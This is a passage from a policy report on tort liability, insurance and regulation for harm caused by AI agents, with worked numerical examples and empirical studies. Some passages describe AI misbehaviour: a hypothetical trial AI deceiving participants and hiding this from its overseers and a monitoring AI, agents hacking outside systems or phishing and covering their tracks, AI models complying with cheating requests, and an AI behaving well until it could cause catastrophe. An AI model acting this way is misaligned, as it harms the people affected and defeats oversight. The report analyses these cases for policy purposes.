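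Lawmakers could instead give developers a privilege that limits the use of their AI safety tests as evidence. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had given companies some form of this privilege for their internal environmental audits. With a privilege for AI tests, developers would no longer be penalized for testing, but victims would lose access to the best evidence and would find it harder to sue a company that found a danger and ignored it. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the environmental privileges didn't give companies proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

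*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favors disclosure requirements and simple, anonymized reporting of incidents to a shared database. It describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies conceal investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, which prevents other companies from learning from them. Anonymous reporting would let engineers elsewhere fix the same flaw without giving the plaintiff a document to use as evidence. But it gives the victim nothing, so it works better alongside a duty to test than in place of one.

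## Where the models predict liability will fail: bankruptcy, catastrophe and shared control

The worked example assumed that the firm could pay $1,000,000 in damages and that it controlled every precaution itself. Many companies that use AI agents meet neither condition. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe, and barring the autonomy defense has little effect on such a party.

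### A firm that can lose only $200,000

Suppose the firm has $200,000 in assets, carries no insurance and pays for precautions out of its revenue. An accident still costs outsiders $1,000,000, but under strict liability the firm loses only its $200,000 before it goes bankrupt. With no precautions, it expects to lose 10% of that, or $20,000. A rich firm whose autonomy defense works 80% of the time also expects to pay a fifth of the harm it causes. The two firms therefore have the same expected costs at every level of care, and both choose no precautions.

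Banning the defense doesn't fix this. If the $200,000 firm also had an 80% chance of winning with the autonomy defense, the ban would raise its expected damages from $4,000 to $20,000, and doing nothing would still be its cheapest option. A strictly liable firm needs more than $400,000 in assets before testing pays, and more than $625,000 before monitoring does.

Under negligence, the firm tests and monitors once it has more than $500,000, because meeting the standard of care frees it from all liability. A firm worth $550,000 would therefore do both under negligence, but would test and not monitor under strict liability.

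Running AI agents takes little capital, so a small company can easily risk causing more harm than it could pay for. A larger one can make itself judgment-proof by running its agents through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

### Harm larger than any company

The biggest developers could pay for most accidents, but not for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would cost it everything it owns.

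Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here and gives a second example with a developer worth $5 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The last two columns below follow from those numbers.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
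| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but a strictly liable developer picks the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive program instead. The arithmetic supports this for the advanced program, since complying would cost $50 million and end the developer's liability. But if the court required the comprehensive program, complying would cost $200 million, and the developer would rather run the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Unless partial efforts also improved the developer's chances with a jury, requiring the comprehensive program would therefore lead to a less safe choice than requiring only the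 advanced one.

Liability can make a developer more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that has caused ruinous harm but is still waiting for the judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a risky product. Success might save the company, and a second disaster would cost it little more.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil's remedy, set out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss. A jury would award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a harm that the company can afford to pay for but that could easily have been far worse.

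*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) uses as its main illustration an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

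A smaller example shows what the award has to achieve. A firm with $2 million in assets can buy a safeguard for $100,000. Without it, the firm's agent has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million disaster. The firm would lose only its $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000 and it doesn't buy the safeguard. Victims would bear the other $48 million, so their expected uncompensated loss is 1% of that, or $480,000.

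Suppose the same flaw has a 50% chance of first causing a near miss with trivial losses. If courts awarded $960,000 in punitive damages after each near miss, the firm would expect to pay another $480,000 and would buy the safeguard.

The award has to grow as near misses become rarer. If the chance of one is 10%, the right award is $4.8 million. The firm can pay only $2 million, so it expects to pay $200,000 in punitive damages. That still justifies the $100,000 safeguard, but not a $300,000 one, which would also be worth its cost to society. Once the chance of a near miss falls below 4%, the firm doesn't buy even the $100,000 safeguard. The clinical trial calculation leaves out this adjustment, so it charges the developer for the full risk only if a near miss was practically certain. However, Weil says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, that courts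 should spread the catastrophic risk across the cases in which victims can collect.

**Estimating the risk.** No one knows how to tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% chance, and the difference would change the clinical trial award tenfold. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on an estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator would, after seeing how the system failed. Jury estimates also don't need to be accurate, as long as they are not biased in one direction.

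That last reply works for a company that can pay any award, but not for one that a large award would bankrupt. If juries are equally likely to award $500,000 and $3.5 million against a firm worth $2 million, the average award is $2 million but the average payment is $1.25 million, because the firm can't pay more than it is worth. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a fixed formula based on a checklist of dangerous features, which would make awards more predictable. Weil thinks many of these features are matters of degree, and that counting them would track the actual risk only loosely.

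Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil doubts that courts will drop this requirement on their own. Constitutional due process also limits their size. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. Weil suggests that a statute could solve much of this problem by giving companies fair notice. But in 2007 the Court also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Weil's award is based on hypothetical harm to such people, and giving companies notice doesn't obviously resolve that objection.

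There may be too few near misses, because an AI capable of a catastrophe might behave well until it could succeed. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if companies expect this, but gives reasons to think some dangerous systems would reveal themselves earlier. One might care only about a narrow goal, such as finishing the clinical trial, and not mind if people caught it afterwards. Another might try to seize resources and fail. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a near miss of this kind, since the agents did limited damage but hacked outside systems without being told to. Weil adds that companies only have to expect such cases, so the threat of liability could deter them even if no company ever paid damages.

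A company might also train its AI to avoid small, embarrassing failures while leaving the catastrophic risk in place. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This is the right condition, but it requires the jury to estimate another number. Weil was still calling for legal changes in October 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

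### Making companies insure

Compulsory insurance deals with the $200,000 firm more directly. Suppose the law requires the firm to carry $1,000,000 of coverage, and an insurer charges a premium equal to the expected harm. The premium falls from $100,000 with no precautions to $10,000 with testing and monitoring. The firm then faces the full cost to society, so it tests and monitors, and it deploys the agent only if the agent earns more than $55,000.

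All of this requires the insurer to see what the firm does. If the insurer can't check and charges every firm the same premium, the firm again takes no precautions, and it no longer has its own $200,000 at stake. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think people overstate how well insurers monitor their customers. They add that catastrophic AI risks might be uninsurable because the losses are so uncertain and unprecedented.

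Weil would require more insurance coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities, during training as well as deployment. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up the money instead, couldn't proceed. The requirement also guards against overconfidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse," in which the company that deploys most eagerly is the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer would make its own assessment of the danger, and would lose money if it were too optimistic.

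But Weil told AXRP that insurance policies seemed to top out at around $10 billion. That covers about a thousand deaths at the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use. Up to that limit, insurance can make small firms behave like rich ones, but for larger disasters Weil's scheme still depends on near misses.

Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer's officers and directors personally liable if the developer causes a catastrophe and had not hired credible outside investigators to look for that kind of risk. They couldn't cover the damage, but their own money would be at risk along with the company's assets.

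### When several parties can prevent the harm

The accounting firm didn't build its agent, and the developer doesn't decide which folders the agent can open. Suppose the developer now does the testing for $20,000 and the accounting firm does the monitoring for $25,000, the same costs as before. The chance of a $1,000,000 accident is 10% if neither takes care, 5% with testing alone, 4% with monitoring alone (a new assumption) and 1% with both. Both companies can pay the damages. The total cost to society, including expected accident losses, is lowest if both take care, at $55,000.

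| Rule | Who takes care | Total cost to society | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, split equally | Only one of them | $65,000 or $70,000 | Both companies |
| Negligence for both | Both | $55,000 | The victim |
| Strict liability for the deployer alone | The deployer | $65,000 | The deployer |
| Strict liability for the developer, unless the deployer was negligent | Both | $55,000 | The developer |

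An equal split of liability fails because each company pays for all of its own precaution but receives only half the benefit, so each would rather rely on the other. If the accounting firm is monitoring, testing prevents another $30,000 of expected harm but saves the developer only $15,000. If the developer is testing, monitoring saves the accounting firm only $20,000.

Negligence works because a careless company pays all the damages if the other company was careful. If the accounting firm monitors and the developer skips testing, the developer saves $20,000 but expects to pay $40,000 in damages. Comparative fault divides the damages only when both companies were careless, which neither would choose here.

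Joint liability lets the victim collect the full judgment from any liable company, which can then seek repayment from the others. It matters mainly when one of them can't pay. Suppose both companies were careless and equally at fault, but the accounting firm has only $100,000. If each owes only its own share, the developer pays $500,000 and the victim never collects the remaining $400,000. Under joint liability, the developer pays $900,000. The developer then has reason to refuse risky customers or restrict what their agents can do, though the accounting firm still has too little at stake. Joint liability does little about catastrophes. Weil estimates that it raises the largest harm defendants can pay for by less than a factor of ten.

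Private individuals who use an agent often can't pay either, and they control little beyond the instructions they give. Making them liable could discourage reckless instructions, but it wouldn't help them find out how an agent will carry out sensible ones. When the user is an employee, the employer usually pays, so the user's care depends mostly on training and discipline at work.

### The deployer that can't inspect the model

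AB 316 stops the accounting firm from blaming the agent but lets it blame the developer. The developer, however, holds the evidence about training and testing that the firm would need. If courts detected the developer's failure to test in fewer than half of cases, the developer would expect to pay under $20,000 for not testing, and so would not test. The accounting firm is also the easier target, because the victim and the jury can see its permissions and logs more easily than the developer's training process.

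Where the law attributes an agent's words or acts to the deployer, however careful the deployer was, the accounting firm's situation is close to the third row of the table. The firm will monitor the model, but it can't test it because it can't inspect it. In principle, a contract could solve this. Testing would save the firm $30,000 and cost the developer $20,000, so both would gain if the firm paid $25,000 extra for a tested model. But the firm would have to verify the testing, or the developer could take the money and skip it.

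Companies can also use indemnity contracts, in which one promises to cover the other's liability. If the accounting firm indemnifies the developer, the developer loses much of its reason to test, and the promise is worth only as much as the firm can pay. If the developer indemnifies the firm, the firm loses its reason to monitor, unless the promise applies only when the firm monitors. Neither contract stops the victim from suing a company that would otherwise be liable.

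Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can also escape its share of liability by letting people download its model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what customers do with it. One that releases the model for download can't, so a hacking victim will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore favors developers who choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a jury can count that choice against the developer.

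The rule in the last row of the table is manufacturer residual liability, which comes from *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021). Under this rule, a negligent operator or victim bears the loss, but if both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect.

In Guerra and colleagues' model, the expected accident loss is (wz/r) × p(x, y) × L. L is the loss from an accident, and p is its probability, which falls as the operator's care x and the victim's care y increase. The operator's and victim's activity levels are w and z, so more use of robots means more accidents. The manufacturer's research spending, r, reduces the risk of every use, however often people run the algorithm. Guerra and colleagues prove that their rule leads operators and victims to take the right care and manufacturers to spend the right amount on research. But because a careful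 operator owes nothing, operators would use robots too much unless the manufacturer charged for each use. The right fee per unit of use is (z/r) × p × L, which is the expected harm that unit adds.

They also place the residual loss on the manufacturer for this reason. The manufacturer can pass liability costs on to customers through prices, but customers have no similarly easy way to pass them back. An AI developer that already bills by usage could add such a fee fairly easily.

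Applying these results to AI agents requires some caution. Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots, where the operator has no control, and treat everyone involved in making the robot as one manufacturer. They also assume that courts can identify a negligent operator. Because a manufacturer escapes liability if the operator was negligent, it has reason to record what operators do, which helps courts. But it also has reason to write instructions that few customers will follow.

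Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, uses a similar idea. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is told to start a profitable internet business and sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under the bill, the victims could sue the developer if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Jurors could presume that the agent had whatever mental state they would infer from the same conduct in a person, though the developer could rebut this. The bill would close much of the intent gap in civil cases and protect deployers that couldn't have foreseen the harm. It might also tempt developers to warn customers about every conceivable crime, so that they could call anything an agent did foreseeable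 and avoid liability.

### Tort law or regulation as the main tool

Weil wants liability to be the center of AI policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to, and would use tort law to fill the gaps. They point out that victims may never learn that an AI was involved, that cases can take years, and that some harms, such as election interference, produce no ordinary injury to sue over. Most importantly, damages can't deter a harm that costs more than the company is worth.

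Weil's main reply is that regulators can't know which precautions to require, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Rules enforce established practices well but are poor at making companies search for better ones. Strict liability rewards that search, but Weil argues that negligence doesn't, because courts ask only whether a company followed known safety practices, not whether it should have released the system at all.

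Ramakrishnan disputes this account of negligence. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to take. A court could apply the same reasoning to releasing a model. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer responded to a complaint about a model's dangerously misaligned behavior by arguing that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that the autonomy defense matters less in litigation than in debates about it.

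The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Weil calls compulsory insurance a hybrid of liability and regulation, and accepts that liability can't handle some risks. For example, if one company published a model that helped its rivals catch up, and this pushed a third company to release something unsafe, no court would hold the first company liable. Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 that detailed rules might be premature and that tort law was the better tool, but by 2026 he thought that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that regulation was urgent.

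For accidents that companies can pay for, Weil's argument for liability is stronger, since developers know more than regulators about how to prevent them. The case for regulation is stronger for catastrophes, because a rule can apply before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on the company's assets. Regulators also need less knowledge than Weil suggests. A regulator doesn't have to know how to build a safe model to require developers to investigate their models and let outsiders check the work.

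### Innovation and the cost of liability

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules. As Weil summarizes the argument, differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers, norms about AI are still too unsettled for tort law, and judges lack the expertise to apply tort law consistently. Weil answers that strict liability avoids the problem of differing state rules because it doesn't require specific precautions, which could vary between states. That is a good defense of strict liability, but most claims about AI agents are for negligence, where courts in different states could require different precautions.

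Insurance requirements would burden small developers with few assets the most, but ordinary liability deters these developers least because they can't pay large judgments (the judgment-proof problem). Exempting them would protect competition by letting them impose more risk on other people.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also raise the previous section's concern that liability can stop projects with public benefits that developers can't charge for. Weil would subsidize those benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting developers avoid paying for the harm they cause. This is sound in principle, but it requires a government that can identify the benefits and will pay for them. Evidence from other industries may help show how many worthwhile projects strict liability would stop in the meantime.

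### Immunity for audits, and no-fault funds

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, grants in *How Should AI Liability Work*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that advocates of liability "have a point." He proposes an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteer. In exchange, a certified developer would receive protection from tort liability when customers misuse its models.

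A developer would know in advance what it had to do, and experts instead of a jury would judge its precautions. But a certifier that set its standard too low would do the same harm as a court that set one too low. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly warn that conditional immunity would discourage companies from exceeding the requirements and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. Ball's immunity is for misuse, so it might not apply when an agent causes harm that no customer wanted.

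The trade also appeals least to judgment-proof companies. The $200,000 firm expects to pay only $20,000 in damages if it takes no precautions, so it wouldn't spend $45,000 on testing and monitoring to gain immunity from liability. Certification would have to be compulsory to cover this firm.

A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund for AI could pay the accounting firm's client even if nobody could explain the deletion, and even if the developer had gone bankrupt.

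The fund's effect on safety depends on how companies' contributions are set. A flat levy costs a careful developer as much as a careless one, so it doesn't reward precautions. Weil makes this objection to taxing AI models by size. Two models of the same size can carry very different risks, whereas every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage. A levy based on each developer's precautions or accident record would restore the incentive, but the fund would need the same information an insurer needs.

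The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear power companies' liability, requires them to insure up to that cap, and largely leaves the public to bear losses beyond it. Weil thinks this makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can enforce precautions even though the operator doesn't bear the full risk. They have no comparable rules for the most capable AI, so a cap would remove a developer's reason to worry about the worst outcomes without an equally strong replacement.

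## Experiments and evidence from other industries: how people and firms respond to liability

The firm in the worked examples compares expected costs and picks the cheapest option. To learn whether real companies do the same when they lose the autonomy defense, a researcher would need to compare how much AI companies tested and monitored under a law that barred the defense for some of them and not others. No such study seems to exist, and none of the research on other industries isolates the removal of a single defense. Researchers have instead studied whom people blame for an AI's act, how people behave when a machine acts for them, and what happened in aviation and medicine when the law changed who could sue.

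### Whether autonomy shifts the blame

Jurors decide how much fault each party bears, so a company could benefit if its AI seems to have acted on its own, even if the judge bars the company from arguing that. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI does it by hacking bank accounts.

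In the second experiment, three groups of just over 50 people each read a different version of the scenario and rated the parties' blame from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, blame fell to 50 for the user and rose to 74 for the AI. In the third version, the AI also set its own goal of gaining power, and the ratings barely changed from the second version. The AI's independence seems to protect the user from blame, but a user who asks for money has also behaved better than one who orders a theft, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

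An AI acting on its own doesn't seem to reduce the blame people place on its developer. The fourth experiment, with about 80 people per version, added the company that built the AI. Blame for the company averaged about 78 when the user ordered the hacking and about 82 when the AI chose it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the first of these versions, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, while in the second it had skipped the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, which suggests that skipping tests may not help a company avoid blame. However, they rated the outcome as less foreseeable for the developer that hadn't tested (about 62, versus 81), and a developer sued for negligence would dispute foreseeability. Differences in the user's instructions may explain some of that gap.

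How a company describes its product may also affect blame. When Carro and Lagnado presented the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, the blame assigned to the user averaged 28 instead of 50. This comparison is weaker than the others because the groups were recruited for different experiments. Still, a deployer's lawyers would have reason to present an agent as a collection of parts from several vendors.

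*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) predicts that observers will hold people who work with an AI teammate more responsible than people who work with a human one, because an AI seems less autonomous. This is compatible with the hacking results, since in both cases people excuse the human to the extent that they think someone or something else made the decision.

The mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, discussed earlier, comes closest to testing the removal of the defense. Jurors could assign fault to the AI at first, but not later. One of the four stories they read resembles the deleted-invoices example: an AI deletes business files from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. In 37% of responses to this story, jurors assigned some fault to the AI. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault because it "deleted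 important business data without checking with anyone first."

Jurors blamed the AI much more often in the two stories where the deploying company had contributed to the harm than in the two where the company had not. They may therefore have placed some blame on the AI that they would otherwise have placed on the company.

How much of the AI's share shifted to the victim or the user depends on the measure. In a story about a leaked manuscript, one juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 12% to the victim, 47% to the company and 41% to the user, so the company's share rose by 7 points rather than the AI's full 15. In 71 of 97 such responses, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. But this juror had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Only 26 of 95 responses gave the victim or the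 user more blame than proportional scaling would.

If real juries behave similarly, telling them that the AI can't bear fault makes the company pay more, but the increase is usually smaller than the share they had assigned to the AI. The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group. Every participant received the instruction, so some of the change may come from second thoughts. The participants also heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. The experiment measures jurors' reactions, not whether a company that expected those reactions would take more care.

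### Giving a machine a goal instead of an order

A manager can get improper conduct from an AI agent without explicitly asking for it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this temptation, with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and instructed it, for example, by writing explicit rules, choosing its training data, or setting a general goal between honesty and profit.

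About 95% of people who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with 12–16% of those who only set a goal for the machine. People also cheated more when they chose the training data than when they had to write explicit rules. The effects appeared whether participants chose to delegate or had to, so they aren't only due to dishonest people choosing to delegate. Some participants instead wrote instructions in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

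When people did ask for outright cheating, the AI models were far more likely than human agents to comply. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task made the models cheat less often but usually didn't stop them entirely.

These experiments show that vague goals appeal to people even without any legal advantage, but no participant faced liability, so the effect of a liability rule wasn't tested. A law that let managers say "I only set a target, the agent did the rest" would give them a financial reason to set vague goals, on top of the psychological one. Barring the autonomy defense removes part of that financial reason, though a manager could still deny intent in a fraud case.

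The results apply best to small decisions by individual employees, such as telling an agent to get overdue invoices paid. They apply less well to a company's decision about how much testing to do, because several people make that decision over months and it usually involves carelessness rather than lying.

### Care in laboratory accident games

Some laboratory games test the economic models more directly, because the experimenter controls the liability rule. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) studied a firm that could pay to reduce the chance of an environmental accident that would hurt other people. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both led to more safety than no liability, as theory predicts.

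Angelova and colleagues also found no effect when the firm couldn't cover the damage, which does not fit the judgment-proof problem. *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, a later experiment, describes this result as striking. People in a laboratory may be reluctant to hurt a stranger even when they would not have to pay for it. The owners of a company with $200,000 in assets may never meet the people its agents harm, so the result is a poor reason to stop worrying about such a company.

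*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* studies a game in which several firms cause harm together. Joint liability gave better results when every firm could pay, but when at least one could not, results were better if each firm owed only its own share. For AI agents, this counts against making a rich developer cover a poor deployer's share. But the game leaves out a developer's power to restrict its customers' agents.

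Liability rules may also affect behavior through norms. In *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019), participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but could harm others, under no law, strict liability or negligence. Enforcement was either full or so weak that harmful choices were still profitable. Liability made participants behave more considerately, and strict liability seemed to have the larger effect. If liability works partly because people learn from it what others expect of them, AB 316 could influence an engineer or manager who never calculates expected damages. Its influence on a company under pressure from investors is much less certain.

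Who receives the money may also matter. In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2024) kept the payment after an accident the same and varied whether it was a fine or damages. People took less care under fines when the proceeds went to a socially useful purpose, perhaps because the payment then seemed less like a loss to society. This slightly favors private lawsuits over government penalties, provided victims can bring them.

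In games like these, participants usually know the odds of an accident and what it will cost. Developers of AI agents know neither with much confidence, and one purpose of liability is to make them find out. The games are therefore stronger evidence that liability increases the use of known precautions than that it leads firms to look for unknown dangers.

### Pilots who could no longer sue the manufacturer

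By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended their product liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. The exemption immediately applied to about two-thirds of the fleet.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compared a sample of 20,000 aircraft on either side of the age limit, before and after the law. The manufacturers could no longer change how they had built the old planes, so any change in safety had to come from owners and pilots. Accidents became about 11% less likely for aircraft that lost liability coverage. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives 13.6% for the published version.

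Owners apparently became more careful once they could no longer recover damages from the manufacturer. They retired about 5% of the older aircraft, flew much less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Some of the fall in accidents therefore came from less flying rather than safer flying, as the activity-level effect in Shavell's model predicts.

The main threat to this conclusion is that older planes differ from newer ones in other ways. The estimated drop was 19% when Helland and Tabarrok assumed that risk changed steadily with age, and 11% when they allowed a more flexible pattern. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft, which should differ little except in how the law treats them, gave a drop of about 15% that was not statistically significant. Two other results support the conclusion. Helland and Tabarrok found no drop when they pretended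 that the law had passed in 1987, and planes that turned 18 after 1994 became about 11.5% less likely to have an accident.

The deployer of an AI agent is the closest equivalent to the pilot, so the result supports the earlier concern that strict liability for developers could make their customers less careful. It has little bearing on the accounting firm's client, who had no part in running the agent and few ways to prevent the deletion.

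The aviation case is also a poor argument for exempting developers. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can change it overnight, whereas a manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold in 1970. An exemption would therefore make the developer less careful as well as making the deployer more careful. The aviation case is more like that of an old model that people downloaded years ago and the developer can no longer update.

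Liability had affected manufacturers before the 1994 law. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes and Piper went bankrupt, though all three resumed production after the law passed. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They conclude that this increase cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%, so people kept flying older planes, and that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

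This estimate is less convincing than the one for pilots because liability costs rose across the whole industry, leaving no unaffected American manufacturers for comparison. The recessions and high interest rates of the early 1980s presumably hurt sales too. But the homebuilt planes suggest a risk for AI policy. If liability made supervised commercial agents much more expensive, some customers would switch to running downloaded models with nobody monitoring them, which would be easier than building an airplane.

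### Doctors whose patients could not sue

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether liability produces useful or wasteful precautions. Active-duty members of the US military can't sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base, but they can if they go to a civilian hospital. Retired service members and relatives of active-duty members can sue in either case.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how doctors behave without the threat of a lawsuit. They compared active-duty patients on and off base, and used relatives and retirees to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to get care where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to the National Bureau of Economic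 Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

Doctors spent about 5% less on hospital patients who couldn't sue and did 22% less diagnostic testing on them. There was no evidence from deaths or readmissions that these patients did worse. This suggests that the tests doctors ordered because of liability mostly didn't help patients.

Civilian and military hospitals may differ in ways the comparison doesn't account for. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz) found notably better outcomes when military families gave birth off base, so the quality of care isn't the same. Service members are also younger and healthier than most patients, which makes harm from a missed test harder to detect. And a doctor who treats both kinds of patient may use the same habits for both, in which case the true effect of liability is larger than 5%.

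For AI companies, the equivalent of defensive medicine would be needless confirmation prompts or a long test report that no engineer reads. An insurer or the government usually pays for a doctor's extra tests, but a developer pays for its own, so it has more reason to drop the useless ones. Needless prompts are the most likely form of defensive precaution because they waste customers' time rather than the developer's.

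*First Do No Harm* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006), a study of childbirth, found more benefit from liability. It examined American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when some states changed their liability laws and others did not. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a doctor might owe, increased preventable complications by 6% and caesarean sections by 5%. Limits on joint liability reduced preventable complications by 13% and caesareans by 7%.

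The second result seems odd because limiting joint liability was meant to protect defendants. Currie and MacLeod explain that the limit ties each defendant's liability more closely to its own mistakes. A doctor can no longer rely on the hospital to pay, and a hospital has reason to keep its share of the fault below the level at which it would owe all the damages.

Such studies can mislead if states change their laws because care is already getting worse. That seems less likely here because most of the laws covered all kinds of injury, and the rate of complications that no doctor could prevent, such as breech births, did not change. A larger problem is that states often adopted several reforms together. About 60% of births under a damage cap were also under a limit on joint liability, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

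Other studies disagree. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry*, found no link between bad birth outcomes and either malpractice premiums or liability reforms. Currie and MacLeod found an effect on complications but not on newborns' health scores. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, looked beyond childbirth and found evidence that certain nonfatal injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped damages.

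Liability can increase defensive precautions while reducing profitable but risky services, so the military and childbirth results conflict less than they seem to. In the military system, doctors ordered fewer tests when liability was lower. Tests cost money and reduce the doctor's risk of a lawsuit. In childbirth, doctors performed more caesareans when damage caps lowered their liability. Caesareans pay about twice as much as ordinary deliveries and carry risks of their own. For an AI company, confirmation prompts resemble the tests, and giving an agent access to customers' bank accounts resembles the surgery. Barring the autonomy defense should therefore lead companies to add confirmation prompts and give agents less of this access, and the reduced access is probably worth more to the people who might be harmed.

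Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would help a victim collect when jurors blame a user who has no money. But in the childbirth study, care improved when states limited joint liability in hospitals, where several people can prevent an injury. An AI agent's developer, deployer and user are in a similar position, so the proposal might compensate victims better while weakening some defendants' incentives to take care.

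Liability is likely to have a smaller effect on AI safety than in childbirth unless logs and testing standards improve. Courts can compare a doctor's decisions with what other doctors do, but they have no comparable custom for AI agents. A patient also usually knows who gave the treatment, while someone harmed by an AI agent may not know which company's model was involved. Both problems weaken the link between how careful a developer is and how much it expects to pay.

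### Suppliers that withdrew, and devices that became safer

Liability can also make a company stop selling. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Other suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers, including those whose products had caused no trouble.

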